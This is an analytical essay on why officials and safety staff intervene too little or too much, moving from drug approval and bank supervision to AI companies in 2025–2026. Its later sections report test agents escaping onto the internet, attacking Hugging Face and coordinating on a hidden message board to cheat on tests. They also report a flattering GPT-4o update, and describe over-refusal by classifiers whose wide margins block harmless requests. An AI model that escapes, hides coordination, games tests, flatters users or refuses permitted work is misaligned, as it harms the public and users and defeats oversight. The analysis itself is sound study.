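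The table shows a simplified version of the calculation. Suppose companies test 100 useless drugs and 100 effective ones, in trials large enough for 80% of the effective drugs to pass at the 2.5% standard. The usual bell-curve formulas give the number of mistakes at other standards. The last two columns add up the losses, counting the less serious mistake as 1 and the more serious one as 10.

| Standard | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs refused | Loss for a deadly disease (a refused effective drug counts 10) | Loss for a mild disease (an approved useless drug counts 10) |
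|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 1.3 | 28.2 | 283 | 41 |
| 2.5% | 2.5 | 20 | 203 | 45 |
| 27.9% | 27.9 | 1.3 | 41 | 280 |

Loosening the standard for the deadly disease from 2.5% to 27.9% lets through 25 more useless drugs, along with about 19 effective ones that would otherwise be refused. That is well worth it if each effective drug matters ten times as much as each useless one. For the mild disease, the best standard is about 1.3%, but the usual 2.5% is nearly as good. In this example, then, the single 2.5% standard is too strict for the deadly disease and slightly too lax for the mild one, and the excessive strictness does far more damage. The 2.5% standard would be exactly right if approving a useless drug were nearly five times as bad as refusing an effective one.

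The best figure for pancreatic cancer may be lower than 27.9% in practice. Useless drugs cost money, and patients who take them may miss a trial of something better. Companies would probably also submit weaker drugs if the FDA were known to accept weaker evidence, and useless drugs would then outnumber effective ones. With three useless drugs for every effective one, the best figure in the simplified example falls from about 28% to about 17%, which is still far above 2.5%.

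Fear of blame doesn't explain these results very well. It would make the FDA too strict about every disease, whereas Isakov and colleagues find the usual 2.5% standard too lax for some. Applying the same standard to every disease by convention would explain both errors. But officials who fear blame may welcome a convention, because following the usual rule is easier to defend than making an exception for a drug that then fails. The FDA can use its judgement and sometimes accepts weaker evidence for deadly diseases, so its actual decisions probably vary more than they would under a fixed 2.5% standard.

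### Supervisors who take turns at the same bank

Bank supervisors intervene by lowering a bank's rating, which usually brings closer scrutiny and pressure to lend more carefully. If they wait too long, the bank may fail. In the United States, state-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor. Many of these banks are examined every 12 or 18 months, with the two supervisors taking turns.

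*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) uses this rotation to compare federal and state supervisors. Both examine the same bank under the same rules, on a schedule set by law. This keeps federal supervisors from looking stricter only because they examined worse banks. The data cover state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010.

Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors also upgraded banks more often, which partly undid the federal downgrades, so a bank's rating could fall and rise again without much change in the bank. According to an earlier version of the paper by Agarwal and colleagues, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and reported lower profits under federal supervision.

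A two-to-one ratio of downgrades doesn't require a huge difference in strictness. Suppose ten banks deteriorate before a state examination, and the state supervisors downgrade seven and miss three. Ten more deteriorate before the federal examination, and the federal supervisors downgrade all ten plus the three that the state missed. The federal supervisors have then made 13 of the 20 downgrades, or 65%. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports the same percentage for banks under one of the federal supervisors, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). State supervisors who catch seven in ten problems at the first attempt could therefore produce the gap, provided that federal supervisors catch everything.

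The gap between state and federal ratings does not show which supervisors are right, since federal supervisors could be downgrading sound banks. But the 2013 version of *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues) found that banks were more likely to get into severe distress later if their state supervisors had been more lenient relative to federal ones. This suggests that the state supervisors were missing real problems. It isn't conclusive, because state supervisors may go easiest on banks already in trouble, where a downgrade would hurt the most, and those banks would be more likely to fail under any supervisor.

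The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the professional association of state regulators, sent the authors a written response in March 2012 (CSBS (2012)). American Banker reports that state regulators disputed some of the data and objected that two of the four authors worked for the Federal Reserve, a federal bank supervisor. The authors could not have chosen which supervisor examined which bank, so that affiliation is unlikely to explain the main result, though it might have affected how they interpreted it.

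### Why are state supervisors more lenient?

The authors changed their explanation between drafts. In the 2012 version, they wrote that industry capture and differences between the agencies' staff could explain some of the leniency. A year later, they attributed it to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the idea that supervisors go easy on banks in the hope of a job there.

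These explanations are hard to separate. A supervisor who spares a bank to protect its borrowers' access to credit may do what the bank's lobbyists would have asked for. If the leniency comes from a shortage of trained examiners, the state's threshold for intervening may be sensible but its tests poor. Better pay for examiners would then help, but stricter instructions would not. However, weak examiners should also give some good banks bad ratings, so a shortage of skill alone doesn't easily explain why the mistakes are so much more often too lenient than too harsh. An unsure examiner might well choose the rating that the bank won't dispute, as the weaker electricity commissioners in Leaver's study did.

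Concern for the local economy need not be a bias either, because a downgrade can reduce lending in a town, and supervisors should consider that loss. But each supervisor sees only part of the total loss. If the bank fails, the FDIC has to repay its insured depositors with money that banks throughout the country have paid in, so most of that loss falls outside the state. A state supervisor who thinks only of her state will therefore intervene too rarely, while an FDIC supervisor will intervene too often if he considers only the insurance fund and ignores the businesses that lose their loans.

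### When officials lean towards caution

Working for the public doesn't by itself make officials cautious. State bank supervisors and FDA reviewers can both stop something risky, but different people complain when they do. When a supervisor lowers a bank's rating, the bank knows at once, and its owners may know the governor. When a reviewer delays a drug, the people who would have benefited don't know they have lost anything until patients organise. The blame for failures also differs. If an approved drug causes harm, the approval can be traced to the FDA, while a bank's failure can also be blamed on its managers, a recession or a second supervisor.

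If blame matters, an FDA reviewer would tend to lean towards caution and a state supervisor towards leniency, because mistakes in those directions bring fewer complaints and are harder to trace to them. Deadlines can push the same agency from caution towards leniency, because they let Congress see and punish delay.

Fear of blame can easily be used to explain any official's decisions after the fact, so comparisons across similar cases deserve the most weight. The rotation of bank supervisors provides one such comparison, although it shows that agencies differ more clearly than it shows why. The military hospitals provide the best evidence that fear of blame itself changes decisions, but the overall effect on care there was fairly small. Removing lawsuits altogether reduced inpatient care by about 5%, and a few of the tests that doctors skipped may have been worth doing.

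## Why do safety staff in AI companies fail to stop things they have doubts about?

A tester in an AI company can rarely stop anything herself, whereas a drug reviewer can refuse a drug and a bank supervisor can lower a rating. She has to convince a manager, who may have to convince an executive, and either of them may not pass her doubt along. If three people in a row each pass along 70% of the doubts they hear, only 34% reach the person who decides. Some filtering makes sense because most doubts turn out not to matter. But people may also drop a doubt because acting on it would hurt their own prospects, or because they can't tell it apart from the ones that don't matter.

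### Overruled by good numbers

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the systems behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the update may have reached many people in those few days.

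OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks made before the launch of a model update. The company ran automated tests, tried the update on a small number of users, and had experienced staff talk to the model, which it called "vibe checks". Some of these staff reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like it. A week later the company described this as "the wrong call".

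The testers could give their opinions of the update, but they couldn't point to a limit that it had exceeded. They were more worried about tone and style than about flattery as such, and no rule for blocking a launch covered those concerns. The tests OpenAI used to block launches dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but it used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch.

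OpenAI should have given less weight to users' approval of the update. It had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it judged the trial by the same kind of rating. Most people enjoy some flattery, so a flattering update could pass as easily as a good one. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the good ones. Their unease raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 25%. If user trials pass 90% of good updates and only 30% of faulty ones, a successful trial brings the chance back down to 10%. If they pass 90% of both, it stays at 25%. A manager who thought the trial could detect the fault would overrule the testers in good faith.

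The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the vibe checks. That seems right, but the problem looks more like a bad test than a bad threshold for intervening. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline or a competitor, though a company would probably rather admit to misreading a metric than to rushing. Incentives may also have influenced which tests existed. Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company was researching users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but its pre-launch checks covered neither. It did have a way to measure whether users liked the product. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics looked good.

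Earlier studies found similar complaints among staff at technology companies. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed people who worked on making AI systems fair and accountable, who described unclear accountability, badly aligned incentives, and employers who acted only under outside pressure. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues found that ethics staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Their concerns were hard to express in the metrics that companies rewarded, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they relied on, so raising an issue became a personal risk. Both studies came before companies had agents that could attack other companies' computers, but launches and metrics still create much the same problem. A tester whose promotion depends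 on the people running the launch has a good reason to keep a vague doubt to herself.

### Warnings that threatened the schedule

In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported, in an article republished by DT Next, that two other OpenAI employees had made a much more specific complaint. Some months before the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they emailed top executives, worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest systems during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the systems could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no further security measures.

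In July, agents in one of OpenAI's tests got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* recounts that they had set up a hidden message board to share ways of cheating on the tests, and that nobody noticed the attack at first. It lasted more than two days, according to California's attorney general.

The journalists saw the messages themselves, so this evidence is stronger than most accounts by former employees. But the claim that nothing was done comes only from the employees. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He also said it recognises "a need to move faster" on security. His quoted reply doesn't address the exchange. The newspaper is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article acknowledges.

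Better monitoring would probably have helped. When another agent reached the internet in September, a monitoring system caught it within minutes. That system came after the July attack, when engineers knew what to look for. Even so, a later review found other cases of unauthorised internet access that had gone unnoticed, so monitoring in the spring might have missed the attack too.

The refusal is hard to defend because the employees were asking only for monitoring, which didn't require OpenAI to cancel anything. Suppose, as before, that a delay is a loss of 1 and serious harm is a loss of 20. If monitoring is a loss of only 0.1 and halves the chance of harm, it is worth having whenever the risk is above 1%. But executives would have noticed a late launch immediately and never known about an attack that monitoring prevented.

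The two employees did speak up, so the problem lay with the people who heard the warning, not with fear for their careers. Outside researchers, who had no promotion to lose, were received similarly. The security company Hacktron found a way into OpenAI's systems and reported it in July. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, a report from the non-profit Objective-See Foundation about a flaw that exposed users' private chats stalled in the official channel until one of the foundation's analysts contacted Stuckey and friends at the company.

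Overload could also explain those delays. A team that receives more reports than it can read will neglect good and bad ones alike, much as investigators do when banks report every transfer. If overload was the cause, urging staff to speak up more would have made the delays worse.

It's also unclear who could have overruled the executives. Employees told the newspaper that Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wasn't closely involved. The board is supposed to be able to remove the chief executive, but Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by the *New Yorker*, describes it as filled with his allies. In October, three dismissed researchers addressed an open letter to board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. With that many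 bodies, an employee may not know which one can stop a test, and each body may assume that another is dealing with the matter.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth before safety. Bonta is arguing a case, and The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations. Pusateri answered that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI over a problem that "every major AI lab" has found. That may be true, but it is also what one would expect if every company is under the same pressure to launch.

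### Do shares make staff reckless?

Safety staff may also own shares in the company whose launches they are supposed to question. OpenAI and Anthropic filed for stock market listings in June 2026, and Hindustan Times reports that the listings could value the companies in the trillions of dollars. Employees with shares lose money if a delay lowers the share price, but they also lose money if a disaster lowers it, so owning shares need not make them reckless.

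Owning shares can give safety staff the company's own bias against delay when other people bear part of the harm, and the bias is stronger if staff can sell early. Suppose serious harm would cost society 20 times what a delay would cost the company. If the company has to pay for all of the harm, a shareholder who thinks only of her shares will want a delay whenever the risk is above 5%, which is also the right threshold for society. If the company pays for only a tenth of the harm, her threshold rises to 50%. If she can also sell her shares before half of such harms come to light, no risk is high enough to make her want a delay, because her expected loss from even certain harm is no larger than her loss from a delay.

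There is little direct evidence of how much owning equity affects safety staff's decisions. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving. He probably means it, but he was describing a hypothetical trade.

From 2019 at the latest until 2024, OpenAI required employees who left to promise never to criticise it, or lose shares they had already earned. Those shares were often most of their pay. The practice became public after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, and OpenAI then dropped it. His refusal shows that not everyone stays silent to keep their shares, but others presumably signed and kept their doubts to themselves, and we have no way of counting them.

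### What is the use of stopping if a rival won't?

When a rival launches a product, a company becomes less willing to delay its own because its customers may leave. Yet delay now does those customers less harm, since they can use the rival's product in the meantime. Rumours alone can set off a race. OpenAI took on a famous mathematical problem in September after seeing claims online that Anthropic had already solved it.

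Competition also gives safety staff a more respectable reason not to stop a release, because the harm may happen anyway if a rival goes ahead. Suppose two companies are about to release similar systems with the same dangerous flaw. Each would lose 1 unit by delaying, the harm would amount to 20 units, and there is an 80% chance that the second company will go ahead if the first stops. By stopping alone, the first company would prevent only a fifth of the expected harm, so the delay is worthwhile only if the risk of harm is above 25%. If both companies stopped, they would lose 2 units between them and prevent all of the harm, which is worthwhile if the risk is above 10%. At a 15% risk, both should stop, but neither has good reason to stop alone.

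In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if its systems became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February 2026, removed that commitment, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It also argued that testing had not produced the clear danger thresholds the old policy relied on, and that governments had been slow to act.

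The argument is sound if rivals would go ahead anyway and are less careful. But Anthropic is judging both points about its own competitors, and it gains commercially from concluding that it can continue. Every other company can reason the same way about Anthropic.

Anthropic's new policy probably weakens its safety team in an argument about whether to pause. Under the old policy, a researcher who considered the safeguards inadequate could cite a written promise. Now she would also have to show that the company was far enough ahead of its competitors, and executives will usually know more about that than she does. But the old promise may also have put pressure on her findings, because managers who believed that a pause would give the lead to a more reckless company had a strong motive to conclude that the safeguards were adequate. The new policy lets them admit that the safeguards are inadequate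 and continue without pausing.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned two weeks before the new policy took effect. In a letter quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He gave no specific reason for leaving, so the letter is not evidence about the pledge.

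If rivals keep a company from slowing down, the obvious answer is for them all to slow down together. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed that development needed to slow. But Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, criticises Anthropic for privately circulating a draft bill that would make it very difficult for the US government to halt anyone's training. Only the commerce secretary could ask for a halt, a single court would decide, and each order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin accepts that Anthropic has reason to be wary of giving the current administration broad powers. Still, safety staff are in a weak position if their company won't stop alone and wants strict limits on who can stop everyone.

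### Optimism that suited chatbots

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years, thinks the company's main problem is its culture. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 major launches and the drafting of the company's current rules for dangerous capabilities. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and that its approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise.

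OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, told NPR that this worked well for chatbots but that agents acting in the outside world need far more care (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

Habits learned on chatbots can explain a lot of under-intervention without any selfishness. If the company can withdraw a faulty chatbot in a few days, a missed intervention might be only twice as bad as a needless one, so staff should intervene once the risk of a fault passes 33%. If an agent can attack other companies before anyone notices, a missed intervention might be 19 times as bad, and the threshold should be 5%. People who learned their trade on chatbots could go on accepting a 20% risk, which was reasonable for chatbots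 but is too high for such an agent.

Overconfidence leads people to underestimate risks they would otherwise act on. A manager may sincerely want to stop any release with at least a 5% chance of serious harm, but put the chance at 1% when it is really 10%. A larger penalty won't help much if he is sure he won't incur it.

Robinson's former colleagues disagree about how much of this is right, and the newsletter thezvi collects several of their replies. Joshua Achiam still works at OpenAI and has reason to defend it, but he called the core of the critique "substantial and correct". Another employee, who posts as roon, called iterative deployment "a massive success" and argued that if the technology has become too dangerous to scale up much further, the industry will have learned this through iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, now regrets helping to popularise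 the idea. He objects to companies releasing systems with flaws they already know about, because they get the product out sooner but learn nothing new.

Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* notes that Robinson is not a programmer or a data scientist. His job was to understand the technical teams' work well enough to explain it to outsiders. He is therefore a better witness on how people at OpenAI behaved before a launch than on how likely a system is to escape human control. OpenAI replied that it makes sure its systems "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds systems back when it needs to. It had done both within the previous few weeks.

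Robinson wants AI companies to work more like airports and nuclear power stations, and he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Aviation is a better model for layering protections than for getting people to stop, since pilots go ahead with the landing in about 97% of unstable approaches. Airlines can tolerate this because other safeguards usually catch the mistake, but OpenAI's other safeguards failed to do so in July.

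### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

The three researchers OpenAI fired deny breaking any rules. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says the company dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping advanced AI systems open to monitoring, and the three wrote in their open letter that he had removed sensitive details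 before sharing anything. In a post quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he said he believed they had been "fired for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

OpenAI answered the letter on 9 October. Its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" but doesn't explain it. The company said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns.

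Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* summarises a later *Wall Street Journal* report on a leak investigation at OpenAI. In September, an article had described a design that improves the performance of OpenAI's Astra system but makes its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The team suspected them of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly in self-deleting messages.

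Some evidence counts against the idea that OpenAI was punishing criticism. All three had openly criticised the AI industry in September and kept their jobs for weeks afterwards. Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, and Korbak had posted that he was glad to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with OpenAI. A company also has a legitimate interest in keeping its designs from competitors. But Wiblin points out that the three received different and rather weak reasons in simultaneous meetings, which made him suspect they were pretexts. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages.

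Both sides may be partly right, because secrecy rules affect safety researchers more than most staff. Many of the people best able to check safety researchers' work are at outside organisations, so these researchers have more reason to share information and more chances to share too much. OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* names them as Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Both had worked on the company's team for controlling future, more powerful AI. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

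The dismissals can discourage other staff whatever the reason for them. Imagine an employee who cares as much about losses to everyone as about equal losses to herself. If she raises a doubt, it costs her *k* in trouble with her employer, and there is a probability *h* that the company listens and stops the release. Stopping loses 1 and prevents a harm of 20 that would happen with probability *p*. Speaking up is worth it to her if *h*(20*p* − 1) is greater than *k*, or in other words if

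*p* > 1/20 + *k* / (20*h*).

If it did her no harm, she would speak up whenever the risk was above 5%, which is the right threshold. The table gives her threshold in other cases.

| | The company listens half the time | The company listens one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaking up costs her 0.1** | 6% | 10% |
| **Speaking up costs her 1** | 15% | 55% |

Fear of punishment and the belief that speaking up is futile reinforce each other. An employee who expects little trouble and a fair hearing behaves almost ideally. Her threshold for speaking up rises to 15% if she sees colleagues lose their jobs, and to 55% if she has also seen executives brush aside earlier warnings. This may be why the three researchers wrote that OpenAI's messages about their dismissal had chilled a culture of open disagreement. It could equally explain why OpenAI was so keen to deny that they had lost their jobs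 for speaking out.

### The doubts nobody hears about

These cases are a poor sample of what happens inside AI companies, because a warning makes the news when managers ignored it and something then went wrong. Staff at one company might raise 200 warnings a year, 20 of them correct. Managers act on 18 of those 20, leaving two for journalists to find. At another company, staff raise four warnings, two of them correct, and managers ignore all four. A newspaper could publish the same story about both companies, although the first acts on 90% of correct warnings and the second acts on none. Readers also don't hear about the first company's 180 false warnings, or how many launches they delayed.

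People who leave in protest are also unusual. Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind over a contract with the US military. In an interview with Shapira, *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, he said that people known within Google for caring about ethics "largely didn't act". Because Turner resigned over the contract, he is not the best judge of their reasons. They may have been afraid, thought they could do more good by staying, or considered the contract acceptable.

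In some failures, there is no evidence that anyone overruled a doubt. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had attacked outside companies during tests. It and a testing partner, Irregular, had accidentally left the test systems connected to the internet. Before that, Anthropic's researchers had taken the Hugging Face attack as proof that their approach was safer. Anthropic works hard on its safety culture, according to thezvi, so the episode suggests that a strong culture doesn't protect a company from dangers its staff haven't thought of.

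Earlier budget decisions can also leave safety staff unaware of problems. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its team for controlling future AI. The *New Yorker* found that the team got about 1% to 2%, according to Tech Brew. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reports. Even when nobody overrules a safety team, it will have fewer well-founded doubts to raise if it can't run the experiments it wants.

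Staff do sometimes succeed. According to DT Next, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of concerns its own researchers raised. By then another public failure would have been very damaging, so executives had more reason to listen. The researchers also had test results, which are much harder to dismiss than a feeling that something is slightly off.

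## When do AI companies' safety measures go further than needed?

Fear of another scandal probably helped OpenAI's researchers be heard over GPT-6.1 Astra, but the same fear could lead a company to restrict or withhold systems that would have done no serious harm. Some users say this already happens. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has admitted that some of its safeguards are too strict.

### What could make a company too cautious?

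Companies tighten their safeguards after an incident. OpenAI applied lessons from the Hugging Face attack to its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, although Astra took no part in the attack. This alone doesn't show that OpenAI overreacted, since it is sensible to learn from an accident. However, its rules are one-sided. They set a level of danger at which a system needs stronger safeguards, but *Path to Astra* mentions no amount of wrongly blocked work that would require OpenAI to loosen them.

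Users also bear most of the harm when a filter blocks a harmless request. They get a worse answer, but the company loses money only if they complain or leave, and they are unlikely to complain about a filter they don't know exists. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with limits on how much it would help people develop advanced language models, and at first did not tell users when those limits applied. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company later made the limits visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". In the formula for a self-interested decision-maker, hiding a limit brings *q*, the chance that anyone notices a needless intervention, close to zero. These limits also hampered people who might build competing systems, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to set them too tightly.

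A safety team may gain staff and standing when a system looks dangerous. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A company should do this if the danger is real, and it is only a suspicion that anyone exaggerated the danger to gain staff.

The charge that companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous is also unproven. It goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, fearing that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. Critics called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full one that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

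Fable 5 attracted similar suspicions. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* describes Anthropic as hyping the system and calling it "too powerful to release". After the US government forced Anthropic to suspend it temporarily, a Reddit user quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* jokingly invited people to try their hardest problems on it and "find out what the government was so worried about". A warning can evidently make a product more attractive, but that doesn't show why the company gave it.

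Investors may not like warnings that AI systems are dangerous. In November 2026 the news site Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought some systems were too dangerous to release. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time that day, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. One morning's share price is weak evidence, and the shares could have fallen for other reasons.

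### Danger ratings given as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons, and better security against theft of the system. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, but could no longer rule it out. In July 2025 OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological risk, without definite evidence that it could help a novice do serious harm. In February 2026 OpenAI treated a system as "High" for cybersecurity risk for the first time, again as a precaution.

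A precautionary rule, under which a company intervenes whenever it can't rule out a danger, is stricter than the threshold formula, which uses the best estimate of the risk. Suppose the right threshold is 5%. Testers estimate one system's risk at 2% but can't exclude 10%, and they estimate another's at 6%. A company using the formula would stop only the second system, while one that had to rule out any risk above 5% would stop both. The precautionary rule therefore leads to unnecessary interventions mainly when testers know little, and further testing should make them less common.

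But both companies released these systems with extra safeguards instead of withholding them. Safeguards can be worthwhile at a lower level of risk than withholding a system. In the earlier calculation, light restrictions broke even at a risk of 2%, so they would be a reasonable choice for the first system.

More dangerous systems followed fairly soon. By August 2026, Anthropic's assessments indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. On 1 September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, one level above "High". In tests, Astra had built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer once the browser opened a file. It had also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control of it.

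This doesn't show that Opus 4 needed its filters, because Fable 5 is a much more capable system. Anthropic also made the biology assessments, so if it was inclined to exaggerate, it could have done so both times. The evidence on cybersecurity is better, since AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

Early ratings also gave the companies practice. OpenAI says it strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with every launch after February. If it had waited for a system that was certainly dangerous, it would have had to delay that launch while it built and tested its first serious filters.

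Even the "Critical" rating is open to some dispute. OpenAI gave it again in November to GPT-6.2 Astra, which found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used software in tests by the company Irregular. But Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that none of the systems tested managed to attack a fully protected target or solve any of the 15 hardest tasks.

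### Filters that block harmless requests

Classifiers are responsible for most wrongly blocked work. These small automated systems check what users ask and what the main system answers. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable Claude system answers instead. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless, to create a "safety margin". Many tricks for getting round a classifier work only on requests close to the boundary between what it blocks and what it allows, so if the margin is wide, users who succeed with a trick usually get nothing dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and admitted at the time that its safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal".

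At launch, Anthropic's Fable 5 blocked almost every biology question. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why dangerous and harmless biology requests are so hard to tell apart. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people from, and scientists isolated toxic parts of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

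Anthropic says the alternative to releasing Fable 5 with a crude filter was to delay it for weeks or months while refining the filter. If one request in twenty was about biology, the delay would have affected twenty times as many requests as the filter did, so the filter was the milder intervention for most users.

On 7 August Anthropic introduced a better filter, which in its tests passed about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker system. Some of the requests no longer blocked may be dangerous, so the drop alone doesn't show how many of the earlier blocks were needless. Suppose Fable 5 receives 1,000 biology requests, ten of them dangerous. The old filter blocks all 1,000 and the new one blocks 150. If those 150 include all ten dangerous requests, the new filter spares 850 people a needless block and lets nothing dangerous through. If they include only nine, it spares 849 people and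 one dangerous request gets an answer. The change is then a mistake if that answer does more than 849 times as much harm as a needless block. Anthropic says it checked that the filter "would still generally trigger" on dangerous requests, but it doesn't say how many the filter misses.

The 85% figure also doesn't measure how valuable the remaining blocked requests are. People can now ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or lab results, but it still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker system, so biologists can't use it for professional research or to develop drugs. These requests may be few, but each may be far more valuable than a question about a blood test.

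Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the next version wrongly blocks 60% fewer cybersecurity requests. This is partly because Anthropic now lets users look for flaws in software, though not write attacks that exploit them. Some of the improvement therefore comes from loosening a rule and didn't require a better filter.

OpenAI has given more precise figures for attacks than for harmless requests. When it tested attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and might interrupt long tasks with no obvious link to security, but it did not estimate how often. It says that Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, which is what a better way of telling them apart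 should achieve. GPT-6.2 was a step back in this respect. OpenAI concedes that it is less useful than Astra even for security work that the rules allow.

### Who suspended Fable 5?

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had given to a few partners for defensive security work. eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* reports that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both systems for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

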